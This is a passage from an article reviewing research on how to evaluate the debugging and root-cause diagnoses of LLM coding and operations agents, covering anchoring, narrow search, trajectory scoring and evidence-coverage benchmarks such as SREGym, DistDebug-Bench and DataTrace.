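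Expert review is slow, and experts disagree. Each patch takes about 16 minutes to review. At that rate, three experts would need about 240 hours in total to each review 305 patches. Any two experts gave the same label to 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's, but they agreed on which patch was better only 68% of the time. One expert's opinion of a patch is therefore useful but not conclusive.

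### Wrong diagnoses

The checks so far show whether a patch removed the cause, but not why the model failed to remove it. Ho and colleagues sorted 59 of GPT-4o's failed repairs by reason. They attributed 44.1% to a wrong diagnosis and 23.7% to tests too weak to expose a bad patch. In another 20.3%, the model lacked information it needed for the fix, and in 11.9% it changed too much.

A test's name could lead a model to the wrong diagnosis. In one bug, the program closed its output when it should only have flushed it (written out any data still waiting). The failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed`, so the model targeted the line that closes the input and did not change how the program handled its output.

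These percentages are for GPT-4o, an old model. It received the faulty method, the test failure and information about the change that introduced the bug, but it couldn't open other files as a coding agent can. The researchers also drew the 59 cases from four groups of failures, so the percentages may differ across all of the model's failed repairs.

### Twelve small bugs that no agent fixed

Newer agents can explore the whole project, but they also fail on some bugs that look easy. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 8 frameworks (the software around the model) with 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved. For 12 of these, the reference patch changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated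 that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for four of the 12 and less than an hour for the other eight.

The researchers compared the 12 unsolved bugs with 25 equally simple bugs that every agent had fixed. Patch size did not explain the difference. The unsolved bugs had more tests that a patch had to turn from failing to passing, 2.4 on average against 1.2, so a partial fix was less likely to pass them all. But three of the 12 had only one such test.

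Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the trajectories of the best agents. In all 12 cases, the best agent found the file that the reference patch changes, and in 10 it edited that file. They trace 10 of the 12 failures to working at the wrong architectural level. For instance, an agent changed the code that calls a function when the fault was in the function itself, or the code that uses a value when the fault was in the code that produces it. In the other two cases, one agent abandoned a correct fix halfway through, and the other didn't know the right commands for mathematics in TeX, a typesetting system.

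Their main example is issue 23476 in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Suppose that someone creates a chart with a resolution of 100 dots per inch (DPI) on a Mac with a high-resolution screen:

1. To display the chart sharply, matplotlib doubles its DPI to 200. It keeps the original value, 100, in a separate attribute called `_original_dpi`.
2. The user saves the chart with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. A method called `__getstate__` decides what to store, and it stores 200.
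3. When the user loads the chart again, matplotlib takes 200 for the original value and doubles it to 400.
4. Saving and loading once more gives 800, and so on.

The reference patch adds three lines to `__getstate__` that restore the original DPI before the chart is stored. The best agent worked for 61 steps. It found the file that contains `__getstate__` and identified that the DPI kept doubling. It then tried to stop the doubling directly by editing four files that control the display.

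But doubling the DPI is correct while the chart is on that screen. The state first goes wrong in `__getstate__`, which stores a temporary display setting as if it belonged to the chart. A test for this cause wouldn't need a Mac. It could set the display scaling to 2, save and load a chart, and compare the DPI with the original value.

The 12 bugs can't be used to estimate how often agents write surface patches, because the researchers picked only bugs that every agent had failed to fix. "Wrong architectural level" is also a broader category than a surface patch. In one of the ten cases, the agent followed the fix suggested in the issue while the developers chose a redesign, and in another, the agent's fix was more general than the developers'. Some of the tasks may also be unfair, like many of those OpenAI audited in the benchmark.

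Stronger models released since then may have solved some of the 12. A pass would be weak evidence of a better diagnosis, though, because models can reproduce this benchmark's reference patches from memory.

### Early edits and long instructions

In the same study, agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Claude 3 Opus typically began editing at once and solved 15.1% of the tasks, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved 79.2%. Agents that spent more of their steps on testing also did better, but the correlation was weaker (0.50), and one agent solved 78.5% of the tasks with hardly any testing.

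An early edit is therefore a reason to look at a patch more closely, but making a weak model wait before editing wouldn't necessarily improve its results. The correlations compare whole agents, and the stronger models both read more and solve more. The six agents that the researchers examined in more detail also kept the same habits across tasks, reading no longer before a large repair than before a small one.

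The length of a trajectory is a worse guide. Hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often, which may explain why every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones.

They also compared frameworks whose instructions differ in length. SWE-agent gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, and OpenHands gives it 5,602 characters, including an eight-phase workflow. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 53.0% of the tasks and SWE-agent solved 33.6%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 3.8. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands and a third framework, Sonar, were only 0.9 points apart.

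Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that prompts matter less as models get stronger. That is plausible, but their data can't isolate the prompt's effect, because the frameworks also give the model different tools. The last comparison doesn't involve SWE-agent. Each agent also had only one run per task, so a difference as small as 0.9 points could easily be chance. Measuring the effect of the instructions would require changing only the instructions.

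### Patches that were better than the official fix

Models sometimes write better patches than developers do. Liu and colleagues ran the official patches for their 46 access-control vulnerabilities through the same tests as the models' patches, and five of the official patches failed. Three didn't block the attack, and one of these also broke a legitimate function. The other two blocked the attack but shut out legitimate users.

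One of the five concerned OpenEMR, a medical records program in which patients could access other patients' appointments by changing a number in the request. The official patch searches the patient's own appointments for that number, using a PHP function that returns the position of the match. Positions start at 0, and PHP treats 0 as "false". The patch therefore stopped attackers, but it also blocked patients from the first of their own appointments in the list. The developers took almost two years to correct this. Gemini 3.5 Flash's patch avoided the problem by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing it with the logged-in patient.

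Another official patch for OpenEMR was meant to restrict access to prescriptions, but it checked for a permission named `prescriptions`, which is actually named `rx` in the system. Kimi K2.7-Code used the right name.

The official patch for a vulnerability in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between applications, passed both tests, but one model's patch also closed a second vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Liu and colleagues reported the second one to the developers, and it is now listed as CVE-2026-63040. The researchers describe the discovery as incidental, so it doesn't show that the model was looking for related faults. An evaluator who took the official patch as the standard might have marked the extra protection as an unrelated change.

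## Judging how widely a model searched

Some models fail because they never consider the true cause, and others because they consider it and dismiss it. The patch can look the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to read the trajectory to tell them apart. A wider search would help only in the first case.

### Reading a trajectory

An evaluator can record four things while reading a trajectory:

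- how many distinct causes the model named
- how many of them it tested
- when it committed to one
- whether it changed its mind when the evidence went against it

Suppose an agent working on the price program writes that the crash could come from the parser, the export or a new library version. It runs `parse_price("1,200")`, gets `None` and starts to edit the parser. It has named three causes but committed to one after a single experiment. Then a second program that reads the same file crashes too, which is evidence that the trouble began before the parser. The agent has changed its mind if it now goes back to the export, but not if it just adds comma handling to the second program.

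Two causes are distinct if they lie in different components or layers, or are different kinds of fault. "The parser rejects commas" and "the parser accepts only digits" describe the same cause. A test of a cause is an action whose result could have counted against it. Running `parse_price("1,200")` is a test because it might have returned 1200, but reading the parser's code a third time is not.

The number of causes a model tests is usually more informative than the number it names, because it can list five causes in one sentence and never return to four of them. The point at which a model commits to one cause is the hardest to identify. The first edit is an easy marker, and agents that edit early fail more often, but a model may have settled on a cause long before it edits anything.

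### Anchoring in six open models

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, turned anchoring into a rule that a judge can apply. They used 300 recorded incidents with injected faults, 152 from a web application called MicroSS and 148 from another called Online Boutique. To isolate the models' reasoning, they processed the raw data beforehand and gave each model a list of alerts from logs, metrics and traces, along with a map of which services call one another and which machines host them. Each model had to rank the three most likely causes and give the location, the type of fault and the path along which it had spread for each.

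In some runs, the model received the whole map at once and answered directly. In others, it explored the map with simple tools, either choosing each step as it went or following a plan it had written first. The six models were open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen 3 (4B and 32B), Command R+ (104B) and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. Even with three guesses, the best of them named the right component and type of fault in 36% of the MicroSS cases and 9% of the Online Boutique cases.

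GPT-5 then read 3,073 of the trajectories and looked for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Its instructions define anchoring as going straight to a definitive cause and offering fewer than two reasonable alternatives. The rule applies only if the model had an opportunity to explore. In one example, a model immediately blames high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk, although some alerts point to them. In another, a model plans to check the machines behind three services but checks only one.

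Riddell and colleagues chart how often each model anchored but don't give one overall rate. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ showed anchoring and related failures, such as contradicting themselves, more often than the Qwen models did. Anchoring was one of the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When GPT-5 found anchoring, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely, than when it found none.

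This association doesn't prove that anchoring caused the wrong answers. A confusing incident could make a model both give up on alternatives and answer wrongly. GPT-5 also had the correct answer as context. It was instructed not to mark a failure just because the model disagreed with that answer, but it may still have labelled anchoring more readily in runs with wrong answers. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 30 trajectories themselves, and the reported agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect).

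The final answers were useless for measuring how widely a model searched, because the task always required three causes. The researchers noticed that models often added a second and third cause just to fill the list.

The data a model is given also affects where it searches. When the researchers withheld the traces, accuracy usually rose, by up to about seven percentage points. Models that had the traces tended to follow the calls between services and ignore other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. The traces were also long and noisy, so a wider search may not account for the whole gain.

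### Stopping at the first anomaly

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on live systems in *SREGym*. The benchmark's 90 problems use applications that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. The researchers inject a fault, and the agent must submit a diagnosis before repairing the system. They ran every problem three times with each agent, both in a quiet system and with "noise", brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and go away by themselves. Stratus, unlike Claude Code and Codex, is an agent built for operating live systems.

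| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses without noise | Correct diagnoses with noise | Read-only commands before the first change, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 21.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 18.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 22.7 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 24.8 |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues attribute this to what they call a greedy approach, in which the agent assumes the first plausible anomaly is the fault and stops looking. In the system without noise, the agents ran an average of about 19 to 25 commands to read the system before changing anything, so the amount they read is a poor measure of how widely they searched. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 diagnosed the fewest faults even though it read the most.

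In one problem, the frontend of a web shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any of their runs. Stratus attributed the failure to another component with a low memory limit, and Claude Code attributed it to the system that collects traces. Both had found something that looked odd but wasn't the cause.

Another case is more troubling because the agents had seen evidence of the real cause. The researchers set an invalid password on a database called Valkey, and a service crashed because it could no longer log in. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, since the service's containers had low memory limits. But they had also seen a basic network connection to the database succeed while the application's own connection failed, which fits a rejected password and not a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that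 sets the password several times as a possible cause and still chose memory.

This last run looks reasonably broad if we count the causes the agent named. The agent failed at the next step because it didn't check which of its two explanations fitted the successful network connection.

A failed repair is also evidence against a diagnosis, and some agents responded to it. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. In some of these runs, they applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom without understanding the fault. In others, they saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. With noise, the averages were nearly equal (1.6 and 1.55), perhaps because the agent often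 ran out of time.

### Narrowing to the wrong files

The same habit appears when agents search code. *DistDebug-Bench* has 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, and the agent must name the blocks of code that contain the root cause. Of the 120 bug reports, 75 have no usable stack trace from the project's own code. For the other 45 bugs, the crash and the fix are in the same place in only 13 cases and in neighbouring code in 6. In the remaining 26, the path from the crash to the fix leads into another component.

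Once an agent has narrowed its search to the wrong directory, its later searches can appear to confirm the choice. In the ZooKeeper bug where agents went straight to the `quorum` subdirectory, a keyword search inside that directory could not find the faulty class, which was in the directory above. The agents saw only code about the quorum and built a coherent but wrong explanation from it.

A small difference between commands can determine whether a run succeeds. For another ZooKeeper bug, both successful and failed runs opened the right log file early. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception" and found the decisive error. The failed runs looked at particular line numbers or searched for messages about leader elections, and found other, temporary errors.

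One trajectory is weak evidence of how widely a model usually searches. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, gave substantially different diagnoses across three attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs.

To measure how often agents move beyond their first idea, the researchers counted "late recoveries", runs in which the files in the final diagnosis were not among the first two source files the agent opened. Of 124 runs with the agents Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, 26 (21%) were late recoveries. Among the 80 successful runs, only 9 were.

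These numbers suggest that agents rarely change course, but the name "late recovery" is misleading. If 9 of the 26 runs succeeded, the other 17 moved on to new files and still got the diagnosis wrong. The success rate was 35% for runs that ended in new files and 72% for the rest. Leaving the first files probably didn't cause the failures. An agent that opens the right file first has no reason to leave, and agents are more likely to start in the wrong file when the bug is harder.

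The failed runs are more useful for judging breadth. In 27 of the 44, the diagnosis still included one of the first two files the agent opened. These could be cases of anchoring, but an agent can also start in the right file and misread it. The other 17 failures need a different explanation, since those agents looked elsewhere.

Newer models do better than older ones on bug reports with few clues, but they still do worse on these than on more informative reports. When reports had no stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the causal blocks if the report named the faulty method and 65.6% if it named none of the faulty code.

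Part of the progress comes from naming more possible causes. GPT-5.5 found 70.0% of the causal blocks across the benchmark, compared with 59.5% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it named 3.6 blocks per diagnosis instead of 2.3, and a smaller share of them were right (37.3% against 45.5%). An evaluator who rewards breadth should therefore also count the wrong causes.

### Rerunning the agent from each step

These measures all depend on someone's reading of a trajectory or on a rough proxy such as the first two files. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how likely the agent was to succeed at each point. The prefix value V(t) is the probability that the agent solves the task if it continues from step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). A failed run ends with a value of zero, so its losses add up to the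 agent's chance of success at the start.

The researchers estimate these values as follows:

1. They replay the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and check that each one gives the same result as before.
2. At every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), they hand the agent the record up to that point and let it continue eight times. The project's tests decide whether each continuation succeeds.
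3. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring points, they test the steps in between to find the drop.
4. They raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.

They also look for a point of no return, the earliest step from which they can say with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success is below 15%.

They applied the method to failed runs on SWE-bench Verified by an agent with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. One run concerned matplotlib issue 25960, in which the library mishandled the spacing between subfigures. The agent had confirmed the bug and started in a sensible place:

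| Step | What the agent did | Continuations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Read the class `SubFigure` | 9 of 32 |
| 6 | Turned to another class, `GridSpec`, in the belief that the spacing must be handled there | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | Stated the wrong diagnosis in full for the first time | 1 of 16 |
| 49 | Ran a test, which passed | 0 of 16 |

The command at step 6 was a harmless file search, but it came with a wrong hypothesis, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. On a smoothed version of the curve, this step accounts for 95% of the loss. The first row also shows that the bug was never easy for this agent, since fewer than a third of the continuations succeeded even before the wrong hypothesis.

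Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through, usually while the agent was reading. In 35 of the runs, it came at or before the first edit. By the time someone sees a bad edit, the model has often been following the wrong hypothesis for many steps.

But in 30 of these 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the loss, so it makes little sense to look for an exact moment of commitment in those runs. In one SymPy run, the agent's chance of success was 6 in 8 at step 5. At step 7, it formed the idea that a function called `cancel()` was producing invalid numbers, and its chance of success gradually fell over the next twenty steps as it pursued that idea. The point of no return came at step 28, and the agent applied its fix at step 34.

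The researchers also asked four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. When the researchers measured 95 of the marked steps directly, 64 showed no drop. In the matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17 and o3 marked step 49, long after the agent had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 models also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did so in only 1 of the 10, but 5 of the 10 steps measured from this person's labels also showed no drop. Readers should therefore take a note that a model "committed at step 17" to mean that it announced its diagnosis at that step.

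A fresh start can help an agent that is stuck. For 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues used the curves to choose a point where they expected starting over to work better than continuing. They then made 240 fresh attempts, each limited to the steps that remained. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. But they estimate that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate, because it would also throw away runs that were going well.

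The method takes too much computation for routine use. Each curve took 331 continuations on average, and about a quarter of the trajectories couldn't be replayed exactly. The method also works only on tasks that the agent solves some of the time. Of 150 tasks, the Qwen agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none, and only 21 fell within the study's range of two to six successes. Even the full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repetitions.

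A drop in the value also doesn't show why it happened. In the matplotlib run, the reason appears in the agent's written thought, but a value can also fall because the agent is running out of steps, as happened in 31% of all continuations. Success is determined by the project's tests, so a surface patch that passes them raises the estimate as much as a real repair does.

### Hidden states as a sign of commitment

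Another approach is to compare the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each question and compared the hidden states of the runs at the same step. They measured the similarity of two states by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point in the same direction, and averaged it over all pairs of runs. A high average means the runs have reached a similar internal state, which the paper calls representational commitment.

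The main experiment used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to look up and combine facts. The more similar the runs' hidden states were at step 4, the less the runs differed in length (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. Hidden states from only three unfinished runs predicted fairly well which questions would produce variable behaviour (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

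The measure detects whether runs have settled, but not whether they settled too early or on the right answer. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions that the agent almost always got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. On hard questions, the link with stable behaviour disappeared.

Much of the link may also arise simply because runs that read the same text end up in similar states. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. Comparing the text is also more practical because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

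Ten debugging runs may agree for a good reason, such as having all read the same correct stack trace, but they may agree just as strongly because they all started in the `quorum` directory. These experiments covered only question answering, so it is still unknown whether hidden states provide useful information about debugging.

### Narrow search and rejected causes

If narrow search were the main fault, failed trajectories would rarely mention the true cause. Some clearly fit this description. In one *SREGym* problem, a faulty disk returned occasional read errors and the databases on that machine crashed. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times in a quiet system, and all nine diagnoses blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling instead of the disk. No agent suggested examining the disk, which is a standard response to such errors.

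In other failures, the agent noticed the true cause but misjudged it. One example is the run that mentioned the password command but chose memory as the cause. Another comes from a problem with two interacting faults, a bad application setting and a limit on the machine's resources. Agents usually found the setting and missed the limit, which produced no error of its own. In one run, Codex searched widely enough to find both, but it wrongly dismissed the setting as a consequence of the limit.

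Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, also found that agents rejected the right answer. They compared sets of diagnostic tools on 375 injected faults in three web applications. Some of their 24 tools only fetch measurements, others analyse them for anomalies, and the most advanced return a ranked list of suspected causes. In a separate set-up, the agent had no ready-made tools and wrote its own analysis in Python.

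Qwen3.7-Plus put the right service first in 82.8% of cases when it had only the tools that suggest causes. When it wrote its own analysis, it reached 85.4% but took more than twice as long. Adding tools for fetching and analysing data sometimes helped the agent identify the type of fault but made it worse at finding the right service. In some trajectories, more searching did harm because the agent gave the new evidence too much weight and overrode the tool's correct recommendation.

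The benefit also depended on the model. Giving agents the tools that suggest causes as well as the simpler ones improved the diagnoses of three Qwen models but worsened those of the smallest, Qwen3-8B. Luo and colleagues report that this model rarely used the new tools, so it could gain little from them.

Results from *DistDebug-Bench* also suggest that strong models get closer to the cause than their final answers indicate. GPT-6 Astra's written explanations included 83.3% of the functions that contained the root cause, but its formal answers included only 59.8%. A mention doesn't necessarily mean the model suspected the function, since an explanation may include it only as a link in the cause chain. Still, the model had often found the right function before giving something else as the cause.

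Riddell and colleagues also found that anchoring was linked to wrong answers about as clearly as other failures were, such as sticking to a claim after contrary evidence, choosing evidence arbitrarily and repeating the same reasoning without progress. Narrow search is a common fault, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main one.

An evaluator who knows the true cause, for example through fault injection, can search a model's failed trajectories for it to see whether the model more often overlooks the cause or considers and rejects it. If the cause is mostly absent, prompting the model to search more widely may help. If the model keeps naming the cause and then rejecting it, the evaluator should look at the step where it did so and ask what test would have stopped it from ruling the cause out. In the password case, a single attempt to log in to the database would have been enough.

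## Scoring the diagnosis apart from the fix

An agent can also give the right answer without understanding the failure. Suppose an agent working on the price program decides that the nightly file contains stray characters, and makes `parse_price` delete everything except digits. The total is now 1,500, and a variant test with "2,500" passes too. But the comma is not a stray character, and neither is the minus sign in "-50", which the shop writes for a refund. The program will now add 50 to the total instead of subtracting it. An agent may also get the right answer with no diagnosis at all, by remembering the reference patch or guessing which of ten services is faulty.

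To tell such answers from sound ones, an evaluator has to score the steps before them. Researchers have tried scoring how far the agent got, how it explained the fault's spread, what evidence it looked at and how orderly its work was.

### From the feature to the fix

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's work into five stages. Each of its 200 tasks comes from a real bug fix in a different open-source web application. The agent gets the code, the running application, a browser and one sentence naming an area to check, but no bug report. One task concerns Focalboard, a project-board tool. When a user shared a board with a colleague, Focalboard saved the colleague's membership but never added the board to the colleague's sidebar. Seeing this bug takes nine steps and two accounts.

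GPT-5.6 Luna judges the first three stages. It reads the trajectory alongside a description of the bug based on the reference fix. For the last two, a second agent operates the repaired application in a browser, following written test instructions. A run counts at a stage only if it also passed every earlier one. These are the averages over 14 agents:

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that passed the previous stage |
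|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature that contains the bug | 75.4% | – |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Passed the target test, which checks the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

Once an agent had found the cause, it fixed the bug about 94% of the time. Far more runs failed because the agent never triggered the faulty behaviour or didn't recognise it as a fault. In the Focalboard task, all four agents the researchers inspected saw the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs, and Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended because the existing unit tests expected no change to the sidebar.

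Agents also rarely tested in the browser unless the prompt told them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser in 2 of the 200 tasks, and its pass rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5%. GLM 5.3 opened it in 6, and its pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%.

Fewer runs failed because of a wrong diagnosis. In one of them, Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced a failed attempt to merge two authors in Audiobookshelf, an audiobook server. It attributed the failure to a case-sensitive lookup, but the real cause was that the program inserted a duplicate.

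All this suggests that finding these bugs is much harder than fixing them. In a further experiment that seems to confirm this, five of the agents received a detailed description of the bug and passed 96.0–96.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.0–51.5% before. But the description for Focalboard nearly gives away the root cause by saying that sharing a board should also put it in the member's default sidebar category. An agent with that description has little left to diagnose, so the experiment can't show how well agents get from a symptom to a cause.

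The 94% isn't proof either. Runs that reached the third stage probably involved easier bugs and stronger agents than the rest, so the other runs might not have done as well even with the right diagnosis. The judge also read the whole trajectory, including the edits, and may have credited a diagnosis because the fix looked right. The target test checks only what a user would see, so a surface patch can pass it.

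Some agents also fixed bugs without getting credit for a diagnosis. Across all 15 agents in the benchmark, the average pass rate on the target test was 48%, compared with 41.0% in the table. The omission of one agent from the stage analysis can account for less than two points of that gap. In the runs behind the rest of the gap, either the agent fixed a bug it hadn't understood or the judge overlooked something the agent had found.

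### Following the fault from service to service

When researchers inject a fault into a running system, they know where it began and can work out how it spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced each known fault forward through its effects to the observed symptom. They tested 11 models on 500 such incidents. On average, the models named at least one faulty service correctly in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of these correct answers lacked a sound explanation. The models named exactly the right set of faulty services in only 20.7% of cases.

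*OpenRCA 2.0* counts a path as either verified or not. *Beyond Fault Localization* gives partial credit instead. Its researchers reconstructed how 500 injected faults spread through an application for booking train tickets. They drew each case as a graph, with a node for every affected service and an arrow, or edge, for every step from one service to the next. At the end of an investigation, the agent has to supply a graph of its own, and two scores compare it with the true one:

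- Node F1 is twice the number of services that appear in both graphs, divided by the number in the true graph plus the number in the agent's graph.
- Edge F1 is the same calculation for the arrows, which must also point the right way.

Suppose that a database fault spreads through a shop as follows:

```text
True graph:     database -> inventory -> cart -> frontend

Agent's graph:  database -> inventory
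                database -> cart
                database -> frontend
```

The agent found the root cause and all four affected services, so its Node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1. But its graph shows the database affecting every service directly. Only one of its three arrows is right, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33.

The study compared nine agents on Qwen3.5-Plus and ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. Some of the results:

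| Agent and model | Correct root cause | Node F1 when correct | Edge F1 when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

No agent had an average Edge F1 above 0.67, even when it named the right service. Changing the model in ThinkDepth.ai raised the share of correct answers by almost 11 percentage points but left the graphs behind those answers about as accurate as before. The stronger model mainly helped with long causal chains. When the distance between the fault and the alarm increased from two steps to five, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 57.1% with Qwen3.5-Plus, but only from 88.2% to 85.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

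These scores measure the agent's final account, and the agent can draw an arrow without first checking it with a query. It could guess some arrows correctly just from knowing how web shops usually work. It could also investigate carefully and still summarise its findings badly.

### Turning recurring mistakes into checks

The same researchers read 154 failed runs by ThinkDepth.ai to see how the agent had mishandled evidence. It sometimes failed to request decisive evidence that was available, misread evidence it had, or made a claim that no evidence supported. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the agent did not check the resources or restarts of a specific component in 63.5% of the failed runs, compared with 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude more often misread which side of a call a measurement described (86.0% against 61.5%), and so confused the service that caused a problem with the one it affected.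 A wider search would probably have helped Qwen more than Claude.

The researchers used these mistakes to design DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools added to an existing agent. DiagGuard gives the agent an overview of the data before its first query. It also makes the agent check its plan for evidence that agents often skip or misread, and reconcile its conclusion with the evidence it has gathered before giving a final answer.

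DiagGuard raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 tested combinations of agent, model and benchmark. But 12 of these combinations used only 57 incidents each, so the smallest gain was two incidents.

The more convincing result comes from the agent ThinkDepth.ai, which ran five times on each of 400 other incidents with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Accuracy was 43.5% without DiagGuard, 48.0% with only the overview of the data, 47.6% with only the self-checks and 52.5% with all of DiagGuard. The full version used 80% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because using only the self-checks took even more tokens and helped less. The experiment didn't test unrelated instructions of similar length, so some of the gain could come from prompting the agent to work more carefully in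 general.

With DiagGuard, agents on the 57 incidents dropped a line of inquiry after an error or an empty result in 4.7% of runs, down from 15.1%. But they misread which side of a call a measurement described in 13.6% of runs, up from 11.8%. DiagGuard seems to get agents to collect more evidence without making them much better at interpreting it.

### Checking what the agent looked at

An evaluator can also ignore the agent's explanation and check which evidence it opened. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does this for faults in data pipelines, where one table feeds the next. In its main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, though nothing has crashed. The exchange-rate table is serving the previous day's rates, and the error passes through the payments table and then the revenue table to the dashboard.

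The accepted evidence consists of the rates, payments and revenue tables. Two agents name the exchange rates as the root cause. One inspects the rates and payments and traces the connections between the tables, covering all of the accepted evidence. The other looks only at the dashboard figure and a build log, covers a third of the evidence, and guesses. *DataTrace* calls a correct answer unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence.

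Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, found the root cause in 48% of runs on average. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, and this share was only slightly lower for better models. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 68.8%, and 14.8% of its correct answers were unsupported.

All 75 unsupported answers concerned faults that produced an explicit failure, such as an error message. In the 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults, like the stale exchange rates, the agent always inspected enough for its answer to count as supported. "Unsupported" is therefore a rather harsh label, because an error message can itself be good evidence. If a column has been renamed and the error message contains the missing column's name, an agent that reads the message has good evidence for its answer, even if it opens no other table.

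The score can also be too generous, because an agent that opens every table covers all of the evidence even if it understands none of it. *DataTrace* therefore reports separately how much of what the agent opened was relevant. The main score is also based on only one accepted set of evidence per task, so in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from symptom to cause could fall below the threshold.

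*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for different routes to a diagnosis. For each of 754 recorded incidents, it defines the facts that an investigation must establish and the observations that can establish each one. The agent can collect independent facts in any order. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without completing the evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. No model was right in more than 78% of cases on the first or 68% on the second, so at least two fifths of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on each had gaps in their evidence. This rate is higher than in *DataTrace* partly because *Cloud-OpsBench* requires all the evidence, while *DataTrace* requires only half.

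Outside such experiments, evaluators are also starting to give credit for evidence. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) describes the 2025 competition that supplied the 400 incidents in the DiagGuard test. Entrants earned points for identifying the faulty component and for covering the key evidence in each type of data.

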